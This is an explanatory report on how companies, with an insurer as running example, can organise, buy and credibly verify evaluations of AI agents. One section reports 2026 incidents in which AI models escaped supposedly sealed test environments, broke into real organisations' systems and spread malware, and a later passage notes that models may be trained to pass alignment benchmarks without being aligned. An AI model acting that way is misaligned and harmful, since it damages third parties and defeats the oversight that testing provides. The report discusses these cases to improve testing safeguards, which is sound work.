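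The shared team should also keep a list of which model each product uses. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on usage data from the monitoring company's customers, found that more than 70 percent of organisations used three or more models. They adopted new models quickly but were slow to retire old ones, and each model in use needs its own testing. Cleanlab found that 70 percent of regulated enterprises rebuilt their agent technology at least every three months, compared with 41 percent of unregulated ones. A company that changes its systems this often needs permanent evaluators, because a project team that disbands after launch can't test the next rebuild.

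A firm with one AI product doesn't need a shared evaluation team. It can use ready-made tools, put one person in charge of evaluation, and have someone outside the project read a sample of transcripts before each release. But being small doesn't remove the underlying problems, since a five-person start-up and a large enterprise described much the same struggles to van der Maden and colleagues.

### Who can delay a release

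Findings that arrive just before launch are easy to ignore. One interviewee described raising problems late in development and being told, in effect, that the product was going live and the company would deal with them later. That left "known issues that nobody's ever going to invest in". Others tried to join discussions while colleagues were still planning the product, and ten of the 19 interviewees spent time lobbying for any evaluation to be done at all.

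The best protection is to agree on the consequences before anyone has seen the results. The insurer might write rules like these (the thresholds are invented):

| Test result | Consequence | Who can make an exception |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays any claim without checking identity | No release | Chief executive only |
| Under 98 percent of answers about cover are right | The agent drafts answers and staff send them | Head of claims |
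| Over 3 percent of refusals don't name a clause | Two weeks' delay for repairs | Head of claims |
| Many answers are too long | Release now, repair later | Product manager |

With rules like these, an evaluator doesn't have to win an argument with a product manager who is due to launch on Monday. The manager can still ask for an exception, but only from someone more senior, who will be responsible if the agent then fails.

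Automated tests can enforce some of the rules. Letting a test block a release is fairly safe, since a false alarm causes only some delay, but letting a test approve a release is riskier. In August, according to Plumb, 32 percent of companies with autonomous agents already let some low-risk changes go live on automated results alone, and another 24 percent were building towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval had risen from 20 percent in July to 42 percent. The size of that rise is doubtful, because the two surveys reached different volunteers and more of the August group made the final decisions on AI purchases. Still, the insurer has good reason to keep human approval for anything that pays out money, given how many companies have seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer.

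The same person needs the power to withdraw an agent after release. In a survey by Sinch, a customer-communications company, 74 percent of large enterprises had rolled back AI agents. A rollback means that something went wrong, but also that somebody noticed and was able to act. The insurer should rehearse one before launch, including how its call centre would handle the extra calls.

Evaluators also need some protection from the team whose work they test. An evaluator whose pay rise depends on the product manager will find it hard to recommend a delay. The insurer can have its evaluators work in the product teams but report to the head of the shared team, who decides their pay and promotion. The shared team can also keep the final test cases from the product team, so that it can't tune the agent to them. These measures make the results more useful to the insurer's management but do little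 to reassure customers or regulators.

For each release decision, the company should keep a short record of the results, the known failures, who accepted them and why, and who will repair which failure by when. Naming a person and a deadline for each repair stops accepted failures from becoming permanent. Only six of the 19 interviewees described writing down their evaluation methods for others to use. One of the six worked on a team that had cards defining each measure the same way for every product, and a file of past decisions, so that new teams didn't have to start from nothing.

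### Test environments that stay closed

To test an agent realistically, a company has to let it take actions, and those actions may affect real systems. Several developers learned this in 2026 while testing how well their models could attack computer systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and they were online. Horne (2026) reports in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* that in one case a model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

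OpenAI's incident, which became public shortly before Anthropic's, was different. Horne reports that its models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a zero-day, a software flaw with no fix yet. A company can't avoid the danger simply by giving the work to a specialist, because an outside partner had built the evaluations in all four of Anthropic's cases, and the UK AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5.

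Finding out what had happened was difficult. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). It had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and published them a week later. In August, while staff were collecting material for METR, a set of transcripts turned up that the search had missed. These contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and found no other case as serious.

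An intrusion had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company with far more testing expertise than an insurer has. Part of the remedy is to know where all the transcripts are, and another part is to watch tests while they run. Anthropic has since added real-time monitoring and hardened its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs tests, according to *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026). Security experts quoted in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* (Simmons, 2026) thought the bigger lesson was about ordinary operational controls.

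The insurer's agent is unlikely to hack anyone, but during a test it could easily pay a real claim or email a real customer to say her claim has failed, because a copy of the claims system contains real bank details and addresses. The insurer should replace these with invented ones, connect the agent to a dummy payment service, and give it passwords that work only in the copy. It should also block all outside connections that the test doesn't need.

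Before each round of tests, an engineer should run a script inside the environment that tries to reach an outside website, send an email and log in to the live claims system. If any attempt succeeds, the tests should not start. The insurer should run this script even when a provider has built the environment. Its contract with the provider should state who watches the tests, who can stop them, who keeps the transcripts, and who tells the people affected if anything gets out of the environment.

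## Which parts of evaluation can be bought, and what is lost in buying them?

The insurer could pay an outside firm to write its test cases, run its tests, read its transcripts, or do all three. The break-even volume shows which option is cheaper, but only if the bought work is as useful as the work it replaces. That is true for some steps, but for others the insurer would get a report it can't use to improve its agent. Since the 1930s, economists have studied whether a firm should make something or buy it.

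### Make or buy

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist when people could buy every piece of work from one another. He answered that buying has costs besides the price, because the buyer has to find out what things cost, negotiate, and agree a contract. Long contracts for services are especially awkward. The buyer can't yet know which of several things it will want done, so the contract describes the work only in general terms and the buyer fills in the details later. By then the buyer is more or less directing the supplier's staff, and it may be simpler to employ them. But managing work also gets harder as a firm takes on more of it. Coase concluded that a firm grows until doing one more task itself costs as much as buying it.

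In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) explains which tasks a firm should buy and which it should do itself. The most important factor is whether the work requires an investment that loses its value outside this one relationship, such as a special machine or knowledge of one customer's business. The market works well when no such investment is needed, because the buyer can easily change suppliers. But when the work does require one and circumstances keep changing, each side can take advantage of the other whenever something happens that the contract didn't foresee, so the firm does better to keep the work in-house. Boeing, for example, outsourced the highly specialised fuselage of its 787 airliner to Vought, which Williamson calls Boeing's most serious outsourcing error on the project. Boeing later took over the plant. Researchers had run more than 800 empirical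 tests of the theory by 2006, and Williamson cites reviews that found broad support, though he founded the theory himself.

None of those tests concerned AI evaluation, but the reasoning carries over well. A company can safely buy work that is standard, easy to specify and easy to check. It should be wary of buying work that depends on knowledge of its own business. The seven steps of an evaluation differ a good deal on these points:

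| Step | Can the insurer specify it in advance? | Can it check the result? | Buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what a good answer is | No, the standard changes as people read | Only by using its own judgement | No |
| Collect cases | Yes for common attacks, partly for claims | Yes, a claims handler can read them | Attacks yes, claims only with its own experts |
| Write graders | Yes for code checks, partly for LLM judges | Yes, against answers its experts have marked | Yes, after its experts have set the rule |
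| Run the tests | Yes | Yes, by rerunning a sample | Yes |
| Analyse the results | No, finding the failure types is the job | Barely, without repeating the work | Statistics yes, error analysis mostly no |
| Decide on release | No | No | No |
| Vouch for the result | Partly | Outsiders have to be satisfied too | Depends on who must believe it |

Williamson notes that a buyer can sometimes redesign a product to be more standard, so that the supplier needs less specialised investment, if the buyer accepts worse performance. Buying a ready-made grader for "helpfulness" involves the same trade-off. Any supplier can provide one, but it won't detect that the agent quoted last year's excess.

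The table may make buying look safer than it is, because it treats the steps separately. If one firm writes the cases, another builds the judge and a third runs the tests, someone at the insurer has to keep all three working to the same definition of a correct answer. Williamson concedes that his theory doesn't yet deal properly with groups of related tasks that need constant coordination. Coordinating such tasks was another of Boeing's troubles with the 787.

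### The argument for reading your own failures

Husain writes in *Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, on his site hamel.dev, that outsourcing error analysis is usually a big mistake. A team learns what is wrong with its product by reading failures, and when somebody else reads them, the people who could fix the product don't learn what is wrong.

Suppose an outside team returns a spreadsheet that labels nine conversations "incorrect information". The label is accurate, but an engineer can't do much with it. A claims handler reading the same conversations might notice by the third one that the customers had all just renewed their policies and the agent was opening the expired ones, and she could tell the engineer that afternoon.

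Husain gives three further reasons. People who don't know the field label superficially. Experts know things about users that they can't fully write down in a scoring guide. And outside readers without a shared context may create more disagreements than they settle.

He also allows three exceptions. Outsiders can do mechanical jobs, such as checking whether a text contains a phone number, once the company has worked out the rules. They can do jobs that need skill but no knowledge of the product, such as judging a translation. And a company can hire outside experts to act as its in-house experts, as the study-tool company AnkiHub did when it paid fourth-year medical students to evaluate its system's medical answers.

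The AnkiHub exception shows that Husain's argument depends much more on what the readers know and whom they talk to than on who employs them. In his warning about superficial labels, he names developers and IT staff, whom the insurer already employs. A retired claims handler on a three-month contract may do better than an engineer who has never settled a claim, provided the handler sits with the product team and can ask questions.

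Husain argues from experience rather than measurements, and he teaches companies to do this work themselves. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviews also showed that keeping the work in-house doesn't guarantee that anyone acts on it. Still, Husain's argument fits Coase's point about services, because nobody can write a specification for failures that haven't been found yet.

### Is a definition of success a competitive asset?

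Henry Wang, a co-founder of the start-up Kaon AI, makes a commercial argument for staying in-house in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, an August 2026 opinion piece on TechRadar. He argues that every company can now rent strong models and standard software to run them, so a company's understanding of what its users count as success becomes one of its few lasting advantages. He says the best evidence of success, such as whether a user returns three days later, is inside the product and can't be interpreted through an outside dashboard. He expects customers to bypass evaluation vendors such as LangSmith and Arize and build their own systems.

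The argument is partly right, because an insurer that lets a supplier decide what counts as a good answer has handed over a business decision. But a company can own the definition without owning the software that applies it. MLflow users already write their own graders and run them in a test runner they didn't build. Wang gives no figures showing that companies are leaving the vendors. Home-made accuracy checks were common in Cleanlab's survey, but few respondents were satisfied.

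His measure of success also suits some products better than others. A returning user is a good sign for an AI companion, but a household customer may return three days later because the agent got her claim wrong.

A few hundred real failures, each with an expert's explanation, would help a rival much more than the insurer's rules for a correct answer about cover. The rival could use the failures to improve its own agent, whereas the rules follow from policy wording that any competitor can read. The insurer should guard its collection of failures, particularly from a provider that also works for other insurers.

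### What a provider can do better

Buying makes the most sense for specialists whose knowledge is the same in every industry. The insurer may need a statistician for two days a month and someone skilled at attacking AI agents for two weeks a year, which is too little work to employ either full-time. Neither needs to know much about insurance.

Tools that many companies have tried are also worth buying. Promptfoo is an open-source program for testing AI applications and attacking them to find weaknesses. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that it had a staff of 23 and that more than 350,000 developers had used it, with 130,000 using it each month. An insurer would never assign 23 people to a testing tool, and with that many users, somebody else will probably run into a bug first. The founders were announcing the sale of their company, so they had reason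 to choose flattering figures. Popularity also doesn't show that a tool's ready-made graders suit household insurance.

Providers may have seen failures that the insurer hasn't met yet. A firm that has tested ten customer-service agents may know that they promise callbacks nobody has scheduled. An in-house team can also become insular. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), a paper about how firms learn from outsiders, cites a study in which project groups communicated less with the outside world the longer their members had worked together. Confidentiality limits what a provider can pass on, but the provider can usually describe types of failure without revealing whose they were. The insurer can test the provider's claim to experience by asking for a list of these types before signing, and the experience isn't worth paying for if the list contains only "hallucination" and "poor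 tone".

Whether buying is faster depends on the job. An engineer can start using a ready-made test runner within a day. A provider that has to learn eight kinds of claim will take weeks, and an existing in-house team will be faster. A team the insurer has yet to hire might not be, since Cohen and Levinthal also cite evidence of considerable delays before new technical staff fit into a firm's work. A company without an in-house evaluation team could reasonably use a provider for the first few months, with its own staff reading alongside the provider's.

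Buying the 133 hours of transcript reading that follow a change of model would be convenient, but the insurer would have to explain the product to newcomers at the worst time. It could instead keep a few retired claims handlers on call and have them mark some transcripts every month, so that they already know the standard. To get more out of each hour, it could also follow Husain's suggestion of having an expert think aloud while reading a handful of transcripts, which can reveal a lot in a one-hour session.

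### Confidential data, lock-in and hidden quality

An insurer's transcripts contain bank details, lists of valuables, and the dates when a house will be empty. The insurer can replace these with invented details before sharing the transcripts, but this sometimes destroys evidence. For example, if the agent confused two customers with similar addresses, new addresses may hide the mistake. In such cases, the insurer can instead have the outside readers work on its own computers, or install the provider's software there. OpenAI has arranged a secure on-site environment for the independent assessors who examine its models, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

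Worries about data can also lead a company to choose its model supplier's own testing tools. Sacra's *Procurement Barriers Favor In-Provider Evals* argues that a bank or hospital can approve these tools more easily because its existing contract and security review cover them. The analysis has no figures on how often this happens, but the reasoning is plausible. The most cautious buyers may therefore end up testing a model with tools from the company that sells it.

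Lock-in develops during the contract. Williamson describes how a contest among many bidders can leave only one realistic supplier, because the winner learns things that the losers didn't. After a year, the insurer's provider knows the policy wordings, has connected its software to the copy of the claims system, and has adjusted its judges to the claims handlers' standards. If a new provider would charge $40,000 to reach the same point, the current one can raise the price of its next contract by almost $40,000 without making it cheaper for the insurer to switch.

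Poor quality is harder to notice in evaluation than in most services. People complain when a caterer serves bad food, but a bad evaluator finds few failures, so its report looks just like a report on an excellent agent. The product manager who wants to launch on Monday won't complain about that report. The insurer may discover a missed failure only when customers do, and by then it can't easily tell whether the provider was careless or the failure was rare.

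### Tools that belong to a model supplier

Anthropic and OpenAI have both absorbed companies that make testing tools, and the tools' customers have fared very differently.

Humanloop sold software for developing and evaluating AI applications to companies such as Duolingo and Gusto. *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* (Bowden, 2025) reports that Humanloop's three founders and several of its engineers and researchers joined Anthropic in August 2025. Tech.co's *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy* cites Anthropic's statement that it had not bought Humanloop's assets or intellectual property. On 13 August, Humanloop (2025) announced that the platform would close 26 days later, on 8 September, and that customers would permanently lose any data they had not exported by then. Humanloop stopped billing and offered yearly subscribers partial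 refunds, but customers could no longer use the platform to test models after it closed.

OpenAI announced its purchase of Promptfoo in March 2026 and said it planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for workplace agents, and to continue the open-source project (OpenAI, 2026). Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would go on supporting a range of providers and models, and so far it appears to have done so. In a guide for customers who are moving their tests to Promptfoo, OpenAI still lists the choice of provider among the things they control there. A gradual decline in support for other providers would be harder to spot than an end to it. For example, Promptfoo might support a new GPT feature on the first day and the equivalent Claude feature two months later. Because the code is open, customers could keep using an old version, but they would then have to maintain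 it.

Those customers are moving because OpenAI has closed its own hosted testing tool, Evals, which also worked with rivals' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains. OpenAI announced the closure on 3 June 2026. According to its *Deprecations* page, existing evaluations were to become read-only on 31 October. The shutdown was due on 30 November, 180 days after the announcement. That is far longer than Humanloop's 26 days, but moving can still be awkward. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer called cboisen reported being unable to find the export button that the guide mentioned.

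Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, points out the more serious danger that if the tests stop running, a company's release software may still approve a release because no test has failed. The insurer should set its software to block a release unless the expected number of results arrives.

Statsig sells software for A/B tests and gradual releases. When OpenAI agreed to buy it in September 2025, OpenAI promised in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that it would continue operating independently and serving its customers, and Statsig told existing customers not to worry. In May 2026, MarTech's *Amplitude and Statsig deal raises questions for customers* reported that another software company, Amplitude, was taking over the brand and the customers, while the people who had built the product stayed at OpenAI. The head of Optimizely, a competitor, called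 the result "a race car without a driver". He had an obvious interest in alarming Statsig's customers, but they had lost the team they had chosen.

OpenAI bought Statsig, one of its suppliers. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, teams across ChatGPT, Codex and other products now rely on Statsig's systems to release features and measure their effects. Williamson would predict the purchase, because OpenAI tests constantly and needs its tools to change with its products. Most companies that deploy AI can't buy their suppliers, so they have to plan for someone else buying those suppliers.

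An evaluation tool could also lose access to models because of who owns it. After SpaceX acquired Cursor, a programming tool, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed 12 November 2026 as the cut-off date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* cites past contract violations by Elon Musk's companies as the reason. A company is less exposed if it has its own contract with each model supplier and the tool sends requests under those contracts.

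None of these accounts reports that an owner tilted scores towards its own models. The harm so far has come from closures and abandoned promises. Bias is still possible without bad intent, for example if a tool uses its owner's model as the default judge and that model gives higher scores to answers written in its own style. The insurer can check for this by having judge models from two developers grade the same 100 answers and comparing both sets of grades with its claims handlers' marks.

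### Why a buyer needs some expertise of its own

Cohen and Levinthal use the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in, and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, if a provider reports that the insurer's judge has a specificity of 0.6 on the new model's answers, only someone who has checked a judge before will recognise that four in ten bad answers are getting through and that last month's comparison may be wrong.

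Hiring a consultant to interpret the report doesn't fully solve this. Cohen and Levinthal think new staff, consultants and even acquisitions are of limited use when the knowledge has to fit in with the rest of the firm's work, because much of what matters is particular to the firm and people learn it only by working there. The consultant can explain what specificity is but doesn't know that most of the bad answers getting through are wrongful refusals, or that the regulator complained about those last year.

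One in-house expert may not be enough either. Cohen and Levinthal note that even when a "gatekeeper" follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues, those colleagues need some background to use the translation. At the insurer, the product managers should at least have read transcripts themselves and know why a gain of 2 points on 100 tasks means little.

The paper also describes a trap it calls "lockout". A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may lose the ability to see what it is missing, and the longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up. A firm needs some expertise to judge how much expertise is worth having. An insurer that outsources all its testing for three years could end up with nobody who can tell a good provider from a bad one or write a sensible brief for the next contract.

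Cohen and Levinthal tested their theory on companies' research spending, so applying it to AI evaluation is an analogy. They also give no minimum for how much a buyer has to know. A sensible minimum for the insurer would be one person who can design and run a small evaluation without help, and a claims expert who regularly reads transcripts from each product. A firm with a single low-risk product might manage with one person in both roles.

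### Contract terms

Williamson's lecture also covers what a buyer can do when it depends on a supplier and can't sensibly do the work itself. The two sides can agree on what he calls credible commitments, such as disclosing information, allowing audits, and fixing a way to settle disputes without going to court. For evaluation, these terms address most of the risks:

| Term | What it protects against |
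|---|---|
| The insurer owns the test cases, expert marks, grader instructions and list of failure types, including those the provider wrote | Having to start again with a new provider |
| After each round, the provider hands over every raw transcript and individual score | A summary that nobody can check |
| The insurer can export everything at any time, in a format other tools can read | Losing data when a supplier closes |
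| The provider gives 180 days' notice before it closes the service or drops support for a model, and prompt notice of any sale | A scramble like the one Humanloop's customers faced |
| The provider doesn't train models on the insurer's data or reuse it for other clients, and deletes it at the end | Leaks to competitors and spoiled test sets |
| The provider gives notice before changing a judge model or its instructions | Scores that move although the agent hasn't changed |
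| The provider discloses any ownership by, or business with, the makers of the models it tests | Hidden conflicts of interest |
| The insurer may include blind checks in any batch | Careless work that looks like good news |
| A named claims expert at the insurer settles disputed verdicts | Outsiders gradually redefining a good answer |

Blind checks are the best protection against poor quality. The insurer mixes conversations that its own experts have already marked into a normal batch, without telling the provider which they are. If the batch contains 20 known failures and the provider catches 12, its estimated detection rate is 60 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, so the insurer should repeat the check before drawing firm conclusions. It should still ask the provider why it missed the other eight. The batch should also contain good answers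 that look suspicious, or a provider could pass by flagging everything. Some of the known failures should come from recent weeks, since the provider may recognise old ones.

The form of payment also affects what a provider reports. A provider paid for each failure will report a lot of trivial ones, and one that earns a bonus if the product launches on time will be tempted to find few. A fixed fee for reading a set number of transcripts avoids both problems. It does reward haste, but the blind checks can catch hasty work. The insurer will keep discovering new things it wants tested, so the contract should also set a daily rate for extra work. Otherwise the insurer will negotiate every addition with a supplier it can't easily replace.

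Some of these terms are worth little if the supplier goes bankrupt or its staff leave together, so the insurer shouldn't rely on a right to export that it has never used. It can download everything once a month, and once a year it can have an engineer rerun a few dozen cases in a different tool to test how easily the insurer could leave. If the rerun takes three weeks rather than an afternoon, the insurer should fix the problem before the contract comes up for renewal.

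## Can a company credibly judge its own AI systems?

A good contract protects the insurer from a careless or failing supplier, but it doesn't help a customer whose claim the agent has refused, or a regulator who wants to know how often that happens. If the insurer announces that its agent gets 98 percent of answers right, the customer and the regulator have to decide whether to believe it. The figure may well be accurate, but an insurer with a much worse agent could have announced the same one.

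### The conflict of interest

The case against self-assessment starts with the company's interest in a good result. A high score helps sell the service, reassures the regulator and lets the launch go ahead. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues on tests of advanced models, adds that this conflict of interest is especially serious when governments base regulation on the results. How much it matters also depends on how great the danger is and whether outsiders can verify the test.

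The company also chooses the tests. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that companies normally write their own tests and grade themselves, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The insurer could test its agent mostly on burst pipes, where the policy is clear, and rarely on slow leaks, where it isn't.

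Finally, the company controls what it publishes. Customers see the report that the insurer released and never learn about the two that it didn't.

A report can lose most of its value without anyone lying if the company publishes only its best result. Suppose half of all agents are sound, and a fair test passes 90 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. An agent that passes has an 82 percent chance of being sound. Now suppose every company runs five such tests and publishes only the best result. If the tests are independent, nearly all the sound agents pass at least one, but so do 67 percent of the unsound ones. The chance that an agent with a published pass is sound falls to 60 percent.

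Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* contrasts AI with medicines, where companies must run clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. Drug companies run these trials themselves, so a company can do much of its own testing and still be believed, provided that someone else decides which tests count and sees all the results.

### What insiders know and what they stand to lose

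The usual argument for in-house evaluation is that insiders know the system best. Even Shayne Longpre, who campaigns for outside testing, credits companies' internal teams with great expertise and deeper access. An expert interviewed for *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) couldn't imagine any past employer submitting to outside assurance, since internal teams usually know both the business and the system better.

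A company's staff know where its agent is weak, which is a good reason to let them test it, but that knowledge doesn't give outsiders a reason to believe the result. The staff can use it to find the agent's faults or to design tests that avoid them, and the customer can't tell which they did.

Defenders of self-assessment also argue that the company has the most to lose from a hidden fault, which is true when the fault soon costs the company money and is easy to trace. If the agent pays impostors, the insurer loses money within weeks, so it has good reason to test identity checks thoroughly. But the insurer saves money when the agent wrongly refuses valid claims, and this fault is harder to trace because many customers will give up and those who complain know only about their own case. The insurer's assessment is therefore more credible on fraud than on refusals, even though the same people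 tested the same agent.

Developers are in a similar position. Customers will soon switch to a rival if a coding model breaks their software, but if a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. For grave risks like this, Thurnherr and colleagues want government to play a bigger role when companies and outside evaluators both have other incentives.

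A company with a strong reason to find a fault doesn't necessarily have a reason to announce it. The insurer can repair the identity check without disclosing the fault or the money it lost.

A company can earn more trust for its own tests by giving up some control over them. It can publish the test plan before it runs the tests, so that readers notice if a result is missing. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could require this pre-registration for developers' internal safety evaluations. The company could also let an outsider pick 100 transcripts at random and grade them again.

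### Flaw reports from outsiders

A company can also invite criticism from people it didn't choose. Longpre presented a proposal from a group of experts in academia, computer security, the AI industry and civil society in his April 2025 talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*. He said that general-purpose AI systems had reached about a billion people in dozens of languages, and that a company's testers probably don't speak all those languages fluently. Outside users include doctors, lawyers and journalists who will notice faults that the testers would miss. Longpre wanted their reports to supplement in-house tests.

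Longpre's model for reporting AI flaws is ordinary software security. Someone who finds a security hole in a major program can usually report it through an established platform, with some legal protection and perhaps a reward. Google alone paid $12 million in such rewards in a year. Longpre found almost no similar arrangements for most other AI flaws, although OpenAI and Anthropic had started small reward schemes. People who found a flaw tended to keep quiet, email one company, or post it on social media before someone else could.

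The group proposed four remedies:

- a standard report form that gives the company enough detail to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency
- a shared system that passes each report to everyone who can help, since a trick that defeats one company's model may also work on its rivals' models and on products built with them
- a "safe harbour", meaning legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith
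- payment for useful reports

The insurer could adopt a small version of this by publishing an address for reports, promising not to sue anyone who tests the agent in good faith, and providing test accounts with invented customers so that nobody has to experiment on real customers. A housing charity might then discover that the agent misreads questions from tenants.

Flaw reports show that a fault exists, but not how common it is. A lack of reports could mean that the agent works well or that nobody has looked. The insurer still needs a planned evaluation to produce the figures a regulator would ask for.

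### Who should write which test?

Thurnherr and colleagues offer a way to divide the work of writing evaluations. Government institutes can write them alone, write them jointly with hired experts, or pay third parties to write them independently, or AI companies can write their own. The memo asks which of these bodies are capable of writing a given test, and then which of the capable ones is most suitable. Its criteria pull in different directions:

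| Criterion | Who should write the test |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Whoever has it, though others can build it up over time |
| Secret information | Government, if the test depends on classified material |
| Urgency | Whoever can finish soonest |
| Importance of preventing the harm | Government, if companies and third parties both have other incentives |
| Access to the model | The developer, or outsiders to whom it gives enough access |
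| Cost | A body that can afford it |
| Skill in the testing method | Whoever has it |
| Ease of verification | Companies and third parties, if others could tell that a test was faulty |

The memo proposes, for example, that government write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because these may need classified information and deep access to the model. Another example is a test of whether a model helps people who have only public information. Researchers can give some people the model and compare how well they do on related tasks with people who don't have it. The memo proposes that government pay several third parties to design tests of this second kind, and perhaps also require companies to write some that others can verify.

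Staff of the UK government's institute, Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio helped write the memo, and all three organisations could benefit from more public money for evaluation. The memo concerns dangerous abilities of advanced models and contains little about household insurance.

Its question about verification is still useful to the insurer. Any experienced claims handler can check the expected answer in a test case about a burst pipe, so the insurer can write these cases itself and let others inspect them. Tests for wrongful refusals are harder to verify, because the insurer profits from such refusals and an outsider can't easily see which kinds of claim it left out. The tests would be more convincing if a consumer group or the industry's complaints body wrote some of those cases.

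### The Gujarat experiment

An outside evaluator can have a conflict of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator who depends on AI companies for repeat business has a reason to keep them happy. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control in India.

In 1996, the High Court of the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to have yearly environmental audits. Each factory chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper: audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

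Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
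2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges took fresh measurements for a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

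Under the old system, many audit results were made up. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

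| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75 to 100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so the drop can't be explained by more honest firms joining the new system.

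The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect. In 2015, Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state, with software that assigns auditors at random.

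### How far the result applies to AI

Companies select most of the outside evaluators of their AI, and the same arrangement caused the trouble in Gujarat. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for third-party audits has the same problem, though they warn that their results may not hold in other sectors.

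Backchecks need something that two people can measure separately and agree on. Much of the insurer's testing qualifies, and in one respect it is easier to check than factory smoke, because a second evaluator can grade the same transcripts. The Gujarat engineers typically arrived ten days after the auditor, when the factory might have been burning something else. As in the search for cheating, checking a few dozen randomly chosen passes is usually enough to find a wrong one. Honest graders disagree on a few cases, so the insurer's regulator would need to know the normal rate of disagreement before accusing anyone.

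Evaluations of the most serious risks from frontier models are much harder to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. Companies therefore can't pay evaluators for accuracy on these risks, because nobody knows the right answers.

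Random assignment also works best when auditors are interchangeable. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year and 34 in the second, all measuring the same pollutants in the same way. Far fewer organisations can assess a frontier model, and each has its own speciality. An AI evaluator may also need months to learn a client's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

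The experiment also depended on a regulator that could impose the new system and punish the worst polluters. If a company faces no consequences after a bad evaluation, more honest evaluators will make the reports more accurate without making the products any better.

The size of the Gujarat effect therefore doesn't carry over to AI, and the 29 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many AI evaluations are false. But the experiment does show that outside experts who could lose their certification can still produce worthless reports when the client picks and pays them, and that the same experts can do much better when someone else does.

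### Ways to protect independence

If evaluators receive a flat fee from a common fund, their income depends less on pleasing any one client. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start. This would make it harder for one developer to punish one evaluator, but evaluators as a group would still depend on the industry. The fee must also cover the work, because an assessment priced below the cost of the testing it describes deserves suspicion.

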